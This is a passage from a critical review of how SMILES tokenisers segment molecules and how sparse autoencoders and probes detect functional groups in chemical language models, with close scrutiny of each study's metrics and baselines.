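In *Exploring Data-Driven Chemical SMILES Tokenization Approaches to Identify Key Protein-Ligand Binding Moieties*, Temizer, Özçelik and colleagues (2022) trained BPE, Unigram-LM and WordPiece tokenisers on about 2.3 million ChEMBL molecules. WordPiece merges pairs as BPE does, but it picks the pair that most raises the likelihood of the data rather than the most frequent pair. They used each algorithm to build vocabularies of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 pieces.

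BPE and WordPiece shared about 80% of their pieces, which is unsurprising because the two algorithms differ in one step. Unigram-LM shared at most 47% with either. The proportion common to all three fell from 38% at the smallest vocabulary size to 33% and then 29% as the vocabulary grew, so the algorithms disagreed on most of the added pieces.

RDKit accepted few of the pieces as valid structures on their own, from 11% for Unigram-LM to 17% for WordPiece. This gives some idea of how much FGCompress depended on its filter for incomplete strings. But validity is a rough guide to chemical meaning. RDKit rejects the piece c1ccc(, although a chemist can see most of a benzene ring in it, and accepts the plain chain CCCCC.

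The average piece was 9 to 13 characters long, depending on the algorithm and the vocabulary size. Temizer and colleagues compare this with extended functional groups, a generalised version of the usual groups, which average about 19 characters, and conclude that the learned pieces are shorter than functional groups. They could have concluded the opposite with a different reference, since a carboxylic acid, written C(=O)O, has six characters and a nitrile, C#N, has three. Comparing lengths also can't show whether a particular piece matches a particular group.

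### Key words for protein targets

With thousands of pieces to interpret, Temizer and colleagues needed a way to pick out the important ones. They borrowed tf-idf, a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document. Here the "document" is the set of molecules that bind strongly to one protein or protein family, and the "words" are the pieces in their SMILES strings. A piece's score for a target is

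score = (1 + log tf) × log(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the piece occurs in that target's strong binders, N is the number of targets, and df is the number of targets whose binders contain the piece at all. One of the data sets covers 81 protein families. With natural logarithms, a piece that occurs 100 times in one family's binders, and turns up in only three families, scores 5.6 × 3.3 ≈ 18. A piece that turns up in all 81 families scores zero, however common it is. The ten highest-scoring pieces become the target's key words.

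The key words looked more alike across tokenisers than the vocabularies did, a result highlighted in the abstract of the journal version (2024). For each key word from one tokeniser, Temizer and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn it into the nearest key word from another. For most targets the average was between 2 and 4 edits, compared with 6 for pieces drawn at random.

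Edit distance is a poor measure of chemical similarity, however. One edit turns C(=O)O, an acid, into C(=O)N, an amide, while S(=O)(=O)N and NS(=O)(=O), two spellings of the sulfonamide group, are two edits apart. The baseline is also too easy to beat, because its random pieces came from the whole vocabularies. The key words for a target all come from the same few molecules, so they would resemble each other even if the tokenisers had cut those molecules up arbitrarily. Random pieces from the same molecules would have been a fairer comparison.

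Temizer and colleagues checked whether the key words from the 8,000-piece BPE vocabulary match known pharmacophores, the parts of a molecule that make it bind to its target. Their best case is carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme with a zinc ion at its active site. Drugs that block it typically carry a sulfonamide group, which binds the zinc, and several of the key words are sulfonamide fragments. Chemists knew the sulfonamide's role long before anyone ran the tokeniser, so the key words match independent knowledge.

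The other cases are weaker. For the enzyme casein kinase 1 gamma, the key words include a pyridine ring and a piece containing trifluoromethyl, both of which occur in one potent inhibitor. But trifluoromethyl ranks second in FGCompress's list for the whole of ChEMBL, so finding it in a drug-like molecule is no great coincidence. For another enzyme, pyruvate kinase M2, the ten key words are:

ccc12), S(=O)(=O)N2CCN(, C2=NN(, S(=O)(=O)N, C(=O)N(C), c2nnnn2, SC, c(SCC(=O)N, NS(=O)(=O) and c5c4

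Three of the ten key words contain a sulfonamide, which occurs in 159 (29%) of the 546 known inhibitors in the data. Temizer and colleagues don't give its frequency among the inactive molecules, so it is hard to tell whether 29% is high. Several of the other key words, such as c5c4, are fragments of ring notation. For a fourth target, Temizer and colleagues put one of the key words, thiourea, into known inhibitors and report better figures for absorption by the body, which is not evidence about binding.

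They also find that the key words are specific to their targets. In a data set with 15 proteins, the 150 key words included 147 different pieces. Much of this is due to the formula, which gives higher scores to pieces that few targets share. Comparing the scores for strong and weak binders is more informative, and that difference was significant for at least half of the targets.

### A controlled comparison

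Heidenreich points out that Temizer and colleagues' tokenisers started from raw SMILES text, without a fixed base set of atoms and symbols, and learned from only one collection of molecules. Their disagreement might therefore come from the set-up rather than the algorithms. To separate the two, Heidenreich gave BPE and Unigram-LM the same 165-token base. The base comes from Smirk, a tokeniser that Wadell, Bhutani and Viswanathan (2024) introduced in *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models* to cover every atom and symbol in the SMILES standard.

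Heidenreich trained 22 pairs of tokenisers, and the two in each pair differed only in their algorithm. The training data were a diverse collection of molecules (PubChem), a drug-like collection (ZINC-22), a collection of natural products (COCONUT), and a catalogue of molecules that a supplier can make to order. The target vocabulary ranged from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Some pairs allowed merges to cross the square brackets that SMILES puts around unusual atoms, and others did not.

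Jaccard overlap measures agreement as the number of pieces in both vocabularies divided by the number in at least one, excluding the shared base. In one PubChem pair with 256 tokens, BPE learned 99 pieces and Unigram-LM learned 97. Ten were the same, so the overlap is 10 / (99 + 97 − 10) = 0.054. Across the 22 pairs, the overlap ranged from 0.010 to 0.161. If the 47% that Temizer and colleagues report is a share of each vocabulary, it corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.31, so the controlled comparison found much less agreement than the uncontrolled one.

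The few shared pieces are also mostly rare. When Heidenreich weighted each piece by how often the tokenisers used it on new molecules, the overlap was never above 0.05. With a much larger vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the unweighted overlap on PubChem was still 0.083. The highest overlap in any of the side experiments was about 0.34, for drug-like molecules with a smaller training set. By comparison, slowing down Unigram-LM's pruning produced a vocabulary that overlapped the old one by about 0.87 or more.

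The two algorithms also learn different kinds of pieces. Between 27 and 37% of the pieces that only BPE learned contain atoms from aromatic rings, usually in runs such as cccc, compared with 0 to 7% of the pieces that only Unigram-LM learned. Those Unigram-LM pieces are mostly chains containing oxygen, nitrogen or sulphur and, for natural products, long runs of carbon with double bonds. Some of them, such as =S=S=S=S=S=S, would look odd to a chemist.

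Heidenreich also compared the tokens with the molecules. The test covers every atom other than carbon that has a double or triple bond, such as the =O of a carbonyl or the #N of a nitrile. A program can find these atoms from the molecule's structure, without a hand-made list of groups. BPE put at least 95% of them in the same token as their bond sign, and Unigram-LM at most 3%. For carbonyls, BPE's share was at least 99.5% and Unigram-LM's rounded to zero in every pair.

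On this test, BPE's tokens match the chemistry far more closely, the reverse of what Bostrom and Durrett found for morphemes in human languages. But the test measures only recall, so a tokeniser that never cut a molecule would score 100%. Some of BPE's advantage therefore comes from using larger pieces.

Unigram-LM's zero is odd because the pair =O is extremely common in molecules, and O follows an equals sign far more often than chance would predict. Under the pruning rule, =O should be one of the last pieces removed. Heidenreich's explanation, that Unigram-LM uses its double-bond signs in long carbon chains instead, mostly restates the result. Heidenreich built the Unigram-LM trainer for this study on top of Hugging Face's standard code. Until someone repeats the comparison with a separate implementation, it's hard to be sure how much of the disagreement comes from the algorithm.

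### Where they cut and how deeply

Two vocabularies can have almost nothing in common and still divide molecules in compatible ways. Acetic acid, CC(=O)O, is seven symbols long, so there are six places to cut it. With the pieces that Heidenreich lists for the 256-token PubChem pair, the algorithms should divide it like this:

| Algorithm | Division | Tokens | Cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | CC · ( · =O · ) · O | 5 | 4 |
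| Unigram-LM | C · C · ( · = · O · ) · O | 7 | 6 |

BPE uses two learned pieces here, CC and =O, and Unigram-LM uses none, so the overlap between their learned pieces is zero. But all four of BPE's cuts are also Unigram-LM cuts, so joining some of Unigram-LM's tokens produces BPE's division. Heidenreich calls a division formed this way a strict coarsening. BPE's division would not be one if any Unigram-LM token spanned a BPE cut.

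For 80 to 99% of molecules, depending on the pair of tokenisers, BPE split the molecule only where Unigram-LM also did, and Unigram-LM made further splits. Unigram-LM used more tokens in every pair, for example 50.9 per molecule against 36.1 in one of the PubChem pairs. The increase over BPE's count was 34 to 51%. Heidenreich gives the gap as 29 to 41%, which is the difference divided by the average of the two counts.

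The tiny overlaps don't prove that the pieces are arbitrary, because the algorithms may differ more in how finely they divide molecules than in where they divide them. Chemistry has levels too. A carbonyl is part of a carboxylic acid, which is part of an amino acid. Two chemists who labelled the same molecule at different levels would share few labels without contradicting each other.

The 80 to 99% figure makes this reply look stronger than it is, because Unigram-LM hardly merges anything. In the pair just mentioned, it averages 1.05 symbols per token on PubChem, so it cuts at about 95% of the possible places, and any division is a coarsening of one that cuts everywhere.

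The set-up also forced many of the cuts to agree. Wadell and colleagues' software splits SMILES at rings and brackets before learning begins. According to Smirk's *API Reference*, merges can't cross these by default, so both algorithms have to cut there. BPE left 89 to 100% of the resulting chunks whole. When it leaves every chunk in a molecule whole, it makes only the cuts imposed on both algorithms, so the two can't conflict. In acetic acid, for example, all four of BPE's cuts fall next to a bracket.

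Heidenreich also reports how often BPE cut through the tokens that Unigram-LM made by merging symbols, which is a more informative comparison. In the 256-token PubChem pair, BPE cut through 47% of the merged tokens that contained atoms such as oxygen or nitrogen outside aromatic rings, and 16% of those that were plain carbon chains. With 1,024 tokens these figures fell to 8% and 1%, because the larger vocabulary let BPE learn the longer chains whole. So the two algorithms do come to cut in similar places, but only once BPE's vocabulary is large enough to include most of the merged tokens.

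The barriers at brackets and rings prevented both algorithms from learning a whole carboxylic acid group, whose text contains a bracketed branch, or a closed ring such as benzene, whose text contains digits. The comparison therefore can't show whether the algorithms would have agreed on those structures.

Heidenreich also tested whether each tokeniser produces the same tokens when a molecule is spelled differently, as it should if its tokens track real units. Random respelling changed 24 to 38% of BPE's tokens and 11 to 22% of Unigram-LM's. The comparison probably favours Unigram-LM unfairly, because its single-symbol tokens survive most changes of spelling. BPE's figure is a more serious problem for the idea that its tokens are chemical units, since the molecule itself stays the same.

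### Chemistry tokens for Llama 3

Merging produces whole functional groups when it is allowed to cross brackets. In *The Tokenization Bottleneck*, Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues (2025) extended the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3, a general-purpose language model whose tokeniser tends to split SMILES strings into uninformative fragments. They started from single atoms and symbols in patents and chemistry data sets, and merged frequent pairs until no pair passed a threshold of three occurrences, which produced 16,795 new tokens. The median length of a molecule fell from 41 tokens to 10, and 4% of the SMILES strings became a single token.

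Kalamkar and colleagues write that the new tokens often correspond to complete or nearly complete functional groups, and they illustrate this with four selected molecules. In COC(=O)c1ccc(C)cc1, the extended tokeniser cuts exactly between a methyl ester, COC(=O), and the ring. Their other examples split less cleanly. In glutamic acid, N[C@@H](CCC(=O)O)C(=O)O, one of the two carboxylic acid groups becomes the token C(=O)O, but the other is in the token CC(=O)O), which also contains an extra carbon and an unmatched closing bracket.

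They also show the fragment [1\*]NC(=O)N[2\*], where the tokeniser produces C(=O)N, and identify this token as a carboxamide. That label looks right for the token alone, but the carbonyl in this fragment has a nitrogen on both sides, which makes the group a urea. Ertl's rules would join the carbonyl and both nitrogens into one group, which the tokeniser has split in two.

Four chosen examples can't show how often the tokens match functional groups, and Kalamkar and colleagues don't report a rate. The ten most frequent new tokens include (=O)N, which is most of an amide, but also C), =C1 and ccc(. Hauser Group is more cautious about its similar tokeniser, *ApeTokenizer SMILES*, and warns in the description that a token may span structural boundaries and need not be a balanced substructure.

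After the same additional training, Llama 3 predicted the exact product of a chemical reaction in 2,507 of 4,062 cases with the new tokens and in 201 cases without them. But the improvement may not be due to the tokens' resemblance to functional groups. Shorter sequences could have the same effect, and so could treating atoms consistently, which Llama 3's original tokeniser does not do. A control vocabulary with equally long but chemically arbitrary pieces would help to separate these explanations. On one task, converting SMILES into a molecular formula, the new tokens reduced the number of correct answers from 357 to 77 out of 2,993, presumably because counting atoms is harder when a single token contains several of them.

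### Choosing a vocabulary without an answer key

The value of learned fragments also depends on how well simpler tokens work. Wadell and colleagues trained 18 models from scratch with 11 different tokenisers, using a tokeniser that gives each atom its own token as the baseline. SMILES Pair Encoding, which Kalamkar and colleagues adapted, and a close relative of it both did worse than this baseline, in the initial training and on later prediction tasks. The fragments may not be the cause, because these two tokenisers can't represent many unusual atoms. About 19% of the tokens they produced on a standard set of benchmarks were "unknown" markers. Kalamkar and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping Llama 3's original tokens as a fallback. Still, nobody has shown that a vocabulary becomes more useful by containing more functional groups.

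A few recognisable chemical fragments do not show that a vocabulary is the right one. Two vocabularies can both contain such fragments while sharing hardly any tokens, and SMILES has no correct division into tokens against which to judge them.

Agreement between tokenisation algorithms is no substitute for a check against known chemistry. At 1,024 tokens, and with merges across square brackets forbidden, only nine pieces appear in the vocabularies of both BPE and Unigram-LM for all three of Heidenreich's main collections. They include long carbon chains, the sulphur-containing chain SCCS and the nitrile group, N#C. The carbonyl's =O is missing, although the carbonyl is a standard functional group and =O came first in FGCompress's list. Keeping only the pieces that both algorithms find would therefore retain the carbon chains but lose the carbonyl.

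## Functional groups inside chemical language models

Even when a tokeniser splits a carboxylic acid across tokens, the model may recombine the pieces in its later layers. Researchers have to examine the model's activations to find out. The external reference is also easier to apply to activations than to tokens, because SMARTS queries can label whole molecules without anyone deciding where to cut the string.

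### From labels to scores

Most studies follow much the same procedure. Researchers pick a list of functional groups, label a large set of molecules with SMARTS patterns, and score every latent as a detector of each group, usually by F1. They then compare the best latent for each group with the model's best neuron, or with the best direction from another set in the same activations.

Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to SMI-TED, a chemical language model from IBM. SMI-TED compresses a whole molecule into one list of 768 numbers, from which a decoder can reconstruct the SMILES string. Because this list covers the whole molecule, they could test only whether a latent's activity matches the presence of a functional group somewhere in the molecule. Other models keep a separate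 list for each token, which allows a stricter test of whether a latent becomes active on the group's own atoms.

Cohen and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 6,144 latents, 80 of them active per molecule, on 5 million molecules from the PubChem database. They then fitted a logistic regression on every latent and every neuron separately to predict each of 14 common functional groups. With a single input, this amounts to choosing a threshold. They split the molecules into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after fitting the threshold on the other four. The published score for a group is the highest F1 that any latent, or any neuron, reached in any of the five parts.

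The table adds one column to their results, the F1 score of a detector that labels every molecule as containing the group. For a group with frequency p, this baseline is 2p / (1 + p).

| Group | Share of molecules | Best latent | Best neuron | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.677 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 | 0.567 |
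| Ether | 36.2% | 0.792 | 0.655 | 0.532 |
| Chloride | 21.3% | 0.802 | 0.533 | 0.351 |
| Primary amine | 8.6% | 0.697 | 0.431 | 0.159 |
| Sulfide | 7.9% | 0.700 | 0.344 | 0.147 |
| Thiol | 0.98% | 0.900 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Acetylenic carbon | 0.76% | 0.933 | 0.079 | 0.015 |
| Azo nitrogen | 0.64% | 0.706 | 0.071 | 0.013 |
| Phosphoric acid | 0.45% | 0.571 | 0.075 | 0.009 |
| Peroxide | 0.22% | 0.667 | 0.043 | 0.004 |
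| Nitrate | 0.10% | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Cyanamide | 0.09% | 0.667 | 0.030 | 0.002 |

The best latent beats the best neuron on all 14 groups. But the highest score for a common group means almost nothing, because always answering yes also scores well. Alkyl carbon (a carbon with four single bonds) occurs in 88.3% of the molecules, and the best neuron scores exactly the same as this always-yes baseline. The best latent scores 0.007 higher. For carbonyl, the latent and the neuron score almost the same, and neither is far above the baseline.

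The five groups from hydroxyl to sulfide are better evidence for the SAE. They are common enough that the scores are based on many molecules, and their latents all score well above the baseline and 0.14 to 0.36 higher than the neurons.

### A perfect score for nitrate

Cohen and colleagues emphasise the rare groups, where the gaps are largest. They suggest that the model has no single neuron dedicated to a rare group, and that the SAE detects the group by combining several neurons. That may be right, but the scores for rare groups are also the least reliable.

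They don't report how many molecules they scored, but the scores give some indication. F1 equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors), where errors are false alarms plus misses. A score of 0.667 is 2/3, which one hit and one error would produce. The phosphoric acid score of 0.571 is 4/7, or two hits and three errors, and the acetylenic carbon score of 0.933 is 14/15, or seven hits and one error. All seven scores for groups rarer than 1% match a fraction with a denominator of 20 or less, as only about one in eight three-decimal numbers do. If the groups were as frequent in the test as in the 5 million molecules, these counts would fit test sets of one or two thousand molecules, of which one or two would contain a nitrate.

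Taking the best of five parts then greatly inflates the score. Suppose each part contains one nitrate, and a latent detects nitrates half the time with no false positives. It scores either 0 or 1 in each part. The chance that it scores 1 in at least one of the five is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, so a mediocre detector would almost certainly get a perfect published score.

The search over units adds to this. Cohen and colleagues pick the latent with the highest test score, and the SAE has eight latents for every neuron, which gives more chances for an accidental match. Cross-validation makes a purely accidental match less likely, because the threshold has to work on molecules outside the four parts used to fit it.

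The low neuron scores may also understate how much information the neurons carry, because of how Cohen and colleagues fitted the thresholds. They gave the molecules with a group and the molecules without it equal total weight. For nitrate, one miss therefore counts as much as almost a thousand false alarms, so the fitted threshold will accept many false alarms. A neuron that exceeded its threshold on every nitrate and on only 3.5% of the other molecules would have an F1 of 0.056, which is the published figure. The best neuron may therefore carry a lot of information about nitrates. The weighting affects latents less because they are at zero for most molecules. Choosing each threshold to maximise F1 would be a fairer test of the neurons.

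The latents are probably better detectors of rare groups, since seven gaps of this size are hard to attribute to luck alone, but we don't know how much better. A firmer test would be easy because the 5 million molecules include 5,167 nitrates. One could choose the latent and its threshold on half of the molecules and report the score on the other half.

### Removing a carbonyl

A latent that detects a functional group well may still have no effect on the model's output. SMI-TED has a decoder, so one can check this directly by setting a latent to zero and seeing which molecule comes out. When Cohen and colleagues zeroed latent 758, the decoded molecule lost its carbonyl and gained a chain of five carbons, while its core stayed the same. Zeroing another latent turned an amine into a methyl group. Zeroing a third replaced fluorine with a methyl group, a hydroxyl group or a different halogen.

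This is stronger evidence than an F1 score, because an intervention caused the molecule to change. But it comes from only a handful of chosen examples, and the five-carbon chain is puzzling, because if the latent represented only carbonyl groups, one might expect the oxygen to vanish and the carbon to remain.

In a larger run, Cohen and colleagues tested the 2,501 latents that were active in a sample of 10,000 drug-like molecules. They zeroed each latent in up to 100 molecules, and for 749 latents this turned molecules into different, valid ones. Changing single neurons never had this effect, which they take as a sign that information about each functional group is spread over many neurons.

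However, the two interventions were not equally strong, because latents were set to zero but neurons only to their average value. A latent's direction also usually involves many neurons, so removing it can shift the activation much further than adjusting one neuron does. A better control would be to shift the activation in a random direction by the same amount as removing the latent does. In a similar editing test on language models trained on ordinary text, partly random SAEs did as well as trained ones. It would also help to count how often the group that disappears is the one the SMARTS label predicts, since changing the molecule in some way, as the 749 latents did, is a much weaker result.

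### Other directions in the same activations

SAE latents can be compared with random directions as well as with neurons. If the activations contain information about amides, some of it will show up along almost any set of directions, including random ones. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) made this comparison in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, using their own small model with six layers and 25 million parameters, which generates SMILES strings one symbol at a time. They trained SAEs with 2,048 to 8,192 latents on each layer.

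Since this model has separate activations for every token, Varadi and colleagues could use the SMARTS patterns to mark which tokens belong to a fragment. Within each molecule they computed a contrast score for every latent:

contrast = (mean inside − mean outside) / standard deviation × √(p(1 − p))

The means are the latent's average activity on tokens inside and outside the fragment, the standard deviation covers all the molecule's tokens, and p is the share of tokens inside the fragment. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is the Pearson correlation between the latent's activity and a label that is 1 inside the fragment and 0 outside. A latent that is active at one fixed level inside the fragment and off everywhere else scores 1.

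They recorded the best score for each of 31 fragments. As alternatives to the SAE they used random rotations of the activations and principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions along which the activations vary most. A selection of the results for the fourth layer:

| Fragment | Best random direction | Best PCA direction | Best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine on an aromatic ring | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
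| Nitrile | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Carboxylic acid | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Benzene | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Ketone | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Amide | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The SAE has the best score on 25 of the 31 fragments, often by a wide margin. A random direction does better on five fragments, including amides and ketones, two of the groups that matter most to chemists. PCA does better on a sixth. Varadi and colleagues' claim that the SAE's latents score higher "consistently" is therefore too strong. The SAE also had at least 2,048 candidates for each fragment, while the model's activations have only 512 dimensions.

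A further column gives 0.00 for the model's own neurons on every fragment, which can't be right. The random directions come from a rotation, which only mixes neurons, so if no neuron correlated with amides, no random direction could either. But the random directions reach 0.49, so the claim that the SAE beats the neurons needs a new calculation.

The latents' scores look low partly because the contrast score expects a latent to be active on every token of a group. Varadi and colleagues show one latent that is active on the second nitrogen of a urea, N–C(=O)–N, once the whole group has been written. This is a sensible place for it, because a model that reads from left to right can't identify a urea at the first nitrogen. Yet in a molecule of 40 tokens, four of them in the urea, a latent that responded only to that last nitrogen would score 0.48 even if it never made a mistake. A score that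 required only one response per group would measure such latents more fairly.

Both studies described so far look for a single unit that detects a group. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, by Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), includes a test that combines many units. For the ten most common functional groups in their data, they compared a probe trained on all of an SAE's latents with one trained on all the neurons of a 32-million-parameter model. The probe on the latents scored higher for seven of the ten groups, by at most 0.04 F1.

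So when a probe can combine units freely, the SAE makes little difference for common groups. This is expected, because the SAE computes its latents from the neurons and can't add information about the molecule. But it can gather information spread over many neurons into one latent. The scores from Cohen and colleagues suggest that this happens for groups such as hydroxyl and chloride. The amide and ketone scores from Varadi and colleagues suggest that it does not happen for every group a chemist would name.

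### Parts of groups

An SAE may miss a group as common as an amide because the model does not treat it as one unit. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) looked for latents at several levels of detail in MolFormer, a 12-layer model that reads a whole SMILES string at once. They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents on five of its layers.

Chemistry has no counterpart to Swiss-Prot, the curated database that researchers use for protein models, so every team has to compile its own list of patterns. Kenneth and colleagues started with the 533 SMARTS patterns that come with RDKit and expanded them by describing each atom within its substructure, such as the charged nitrogen of a nitro group. They added about 2,500 patterns by collecting atoms together with their neighbours from real molecules. The final list has nearly 5,000 entries of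 three types: single atoms, atoms within a substructure, and whole substructures.

A latent counted as a match if its F1 with some pattern was at least 0.5. Kenneth and colleagues first looked for matches on about 250,000 molecules and then required them to hold on another 250,000, which largely removes the inflation that comes from picking the best of many. But 0.5 is a low threshold. A latent reaches it even if half of its responses are wrong and it misses half of the true cases. By the always-yes formula, a latent that is active on every atom also passes for any pattern that covers at least a third of the atoms, as "carbon" does in most molecules. And with nearly 5,000 patterns, a latent has many chances to match something. The number of matched latents therefore depends as much on the list and the threshold as on MolFormer.

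Early layers mostly have latents for single atoms, and latents for atoms in a particular context become common in the middle layers. The number of latents for whole substructures shows no clear trend with depth. In their discussion, Kenneth and colleagues describe a progression from atoms to substructures, but their counts support only the shift from single atoms to atoms in context.

They suggest that MolFormer represents functional groups as combinations of shared parts. It appears to have latents for the pairs C=O, C–N and C–O, rather than one latent for carboxylic acids and another for amides. An amide activates the C=O and C–N latents, and a carboxylic acid activates the C=O and C–O latents. The same few latents can therefore describe many groups. This would explain why a search for an amide latent finds no good match, since the C=O latent is also active on acids, esters and ketones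 and would have low precision for amides.

Pairs alone can't distinguish acids from esters, though. Methyl acetate, an ester, contains C=O and C–O just as acetic acid does. To tell them apart, the model must also represent what is attached to the single-bonded oxygen. Nobody has yet tested whether a small, fixed combination of latents identifies acids and excludes esters. That would test the shared-parts idea better than more scores for single latents would.

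The scoring may also have missed some latents that identify whole functional groups. For whole substructures, Kenneth and colleagues counted a group as found only if the latent was active on every one of its atoms, so a latent that responded to two of the three atoms in every carboxylic acid would have a recall of zero. The rule probably excludes some latents of this kind, since the urea latent in the other model responds mainly to a single atom.

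Kenneth and colleagues also used the latents to predict 21 drug-relevant properties. For mutagenicity, the tendency to damage DNA, the three most influential latents in a linear model respond to nitrogen-nitrogen bonds, nitro groups and azides, all of which chemists recognize as warning signs. Yet removing the top three latents for a task made little difference to the predictions, and performance fell clearly only after they removed 512 or more. So a latent can match a group that chemists associate with a property without being essential for predicting that property.

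### The same molecule written differently

Some of MolFormer's latents track the SMILES text rather than the molecule. Kenneth and colleagues found latents whose activity rises or falls steadily along the string. One in the first layer responds to non-aromatic carbons, more strongly the later they appear. Another, in the sixth, responds to closing brackets, more weakly the later they appear. Such latents are most common in the early layers. They presumably help the model parse SMILES, but they don't correspond to functional groups.

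Respelling a molecule directly tests whether a latent represents a functional group or only its spelling. A latent that represents carboxylic acids should respond in the same way to CC(=O)O and OC(C)=O, because both strings describe the same molecule. The test needs no list of functional groups, so it is useful where such a list may be incomplete. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. A latent that responds to the letter N will also pass, because a nitrogen is written as N in every spelling of the molecule.

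Varadi and colleagues ran the test on their own model and measured how many active latents the two spellings share. With the largest SAE, the Jaccard overlap was 0.99 in the first layer and 0.22 in the last. With the smallest, it was 0.94 and 0.60. High overlap in the first layer is unsurprising, because that layer does little more than register the symbols, which are mostly the same in both spellings. Overlap is low in the last layer partly because the model has to predict the next symbol, which depends on the spelling. The larger SAE apparently uses many of its extra latents for such details, so a bigger dictionary does not necessarily capture chemistry better.

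That explanation doesn't apply to MolFormer, which reads the whole string before producing anything. Kenneth and colleagues gave it about 100,000 pairs of standard and non-standard spellings, and about 300,000 pairs of a standard spelling and a damaged copy, made for example by deleting a bracket. The damaged strings don't describe a molecule, yet their latents were closer to those of the original than the latents of a correct respelling were. Damaging a string leaves nearly all its symbols in order, while respelling it rearranges them.

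To test whether the position latents were responsible, they took 21,545 pairs of equal length and set the position latents in the non-standard spelling to their values in the standard one. After this correction in layers 1, 3 and 6, only one of the other latents in layer 9 still differed strongly between spellings, and none in layer 12 did. Correcting layer 1 alone increased the differences in layer 3. The result supports their view that disturbed position latents disrupt latents in later layers. Correcting an equal number of latents unrelated to position would show how specific the effect is.

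Both models were trained only on standard spellings, so these results may exaggerate how superficial the latents are. The latents' responses may have changed partly because the spellings were unfamiliar, not just because the symbols were in a different order. The same amide group can be written forwards in one molecule's standard spelling and backwards in another's. Comparing a latent's responses to these two cases would test whether it tracks the group, without relying on unfamiliar spellings.

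### What an untrained network can detect

All the comparisons so far are between units of one trained model. Only a comparison with untrained networks can show how much of the information comes from training and how much from the notation, which itself encodes a good deal of chemistry.

In *Probing Chemical Language Models*, Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026) made this comparison with eight trained models, six of them versions of ChemBERTa, and six untrained counterparts. There are only six counterparts because three of the trained models share a design. They used RDKit to label molecules for 78 substructures. For each substructure and each layer, they trained a linear probe on the activations at a special marker that can gather information from the whole string, and tested it on about 20,000 molecules.

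They averaged two F1 scores, one for detecting molecules that have the substructure and one for detecting those that lack it. This prevents a detector that always predicts the substructure is present from scoring well on common groups. Such a detector gets 0 on the second F1, so its score for alkyl carbon would drop from 0.938 to 0.469.

The untrained networks detected rings very well, even in the first layer. Karnysheva and colleagues attribute this to the lower-case letters that SMILES uses for aromatic atoms. A molecule contains an aromatic ring if its string contains a lower-case c, n, o or s as an atom. An untrained network assigns each symbol its own random list of numbers and then mixes these lists, but traces of the symbols remain, and a probe can learn to detect them. The digits that mark ring closures probably help with other rings in the same way. Training improved ring detection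 little, and it slightly lowered the scores for aromatic and most other non-saturated rings in the upper layers.

In any of these models, a latent or probe that scores well on benzene may have learned something about molecules, or it may have learned to spot a lower-case c. One can't tell which from the score without an untrained control.

Training made a larger difference for the 66 substructures that are not rings. Every trained model improved substantially on carboxylic acids, phenols, amides and ketones, mostly in the middle and upper layers. These groups cannot be identified from the symbols without their order. For example, propanoic acid, CCC(=O)O, and methyl acetate, COC(C)=O, consist of the same symbols, and only the order distinguishes the first, an acid, from the second, an ester. To separate such molecules, a probe needs activations that reflect which atoms are connected, and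 training evidently helps to produce them. This is the best evidence in these five studies that chemical language models learn functional groups from their data.

Training raised the average scores of two early ChemBERTa models little or not at all. In every model, it lowered the scores for aromatic nitrogens and for thiophene, thiazole and furan, which are small aromatic rings containing sulphur, nitrogen or oxygen. Karnysheva and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples, and further training on molecules with these rings did raise the scores. Another possible reason is that these rings are easy to detect from a single letter, such as the s in thiophene, and a trained network may keep less of that raw information in its upper layers.

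Halogens show that the tokeniser can limit what the model represents. The three ChemBERTa-2 models have a faulty tokeniser that can turn Cl (chlorine) into C (carbon) and Br (bromine) into B (boron). When this happens, further training cannot recover the distinction. After extra training on halogen-containing molecules, all three models approached the same maximum score, which their untrained counterpart had also reached. Models with other tokenisers scored substantially higher.

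The most impressive result in this area also lacks this control. Varadi and colleagues trained a probe to predict how many more bonds an atom can form, given its element, its charge and the bonds already written. After the =O in CC(=O)O, the second carbon has used three of its four bonds and can form one more. The probe's accuracy rose from 81.36% in the first layer to 99.08% in the fourth. The model must track available bonds in some form to write valid molecules, and the rise across layers suggests that it combines information from several tokens. But an untrained network, or a rule that guesses the most common answer for each element, might also score high. Without those baselines, we can't tell how much of the 99% accuracy is due to training.

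Varadi and colleagues tested whether the direction found by the probe affects the output. Adding it to the activations made double and triple bonds more likely and single bonds less likely, as one would predict for an atom that can still form more bonds. At the strongest setting, the score for a triple bond rose by 0.047 on a logarithmic scale, which raises its odds by about 5% relative to a symbol whose score stays the same. The intervention rarely changed which symbol the model chose. Because the effect was small, the model probably relies on other information as well.

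Karnysheva and colleagues examined whether the models use functional groups by training the models further to predict lipophilicity, a molecule's tendency to dissolve in fats. Carboxylic acids strongly reduce lipophilicity, and the probes' scores for them rose in nearly all the trained models. On average, scores changed more for substructures that matter for lipophilicity than for those that don't. This is consistent with the models using these groups to predict lipophilicity.

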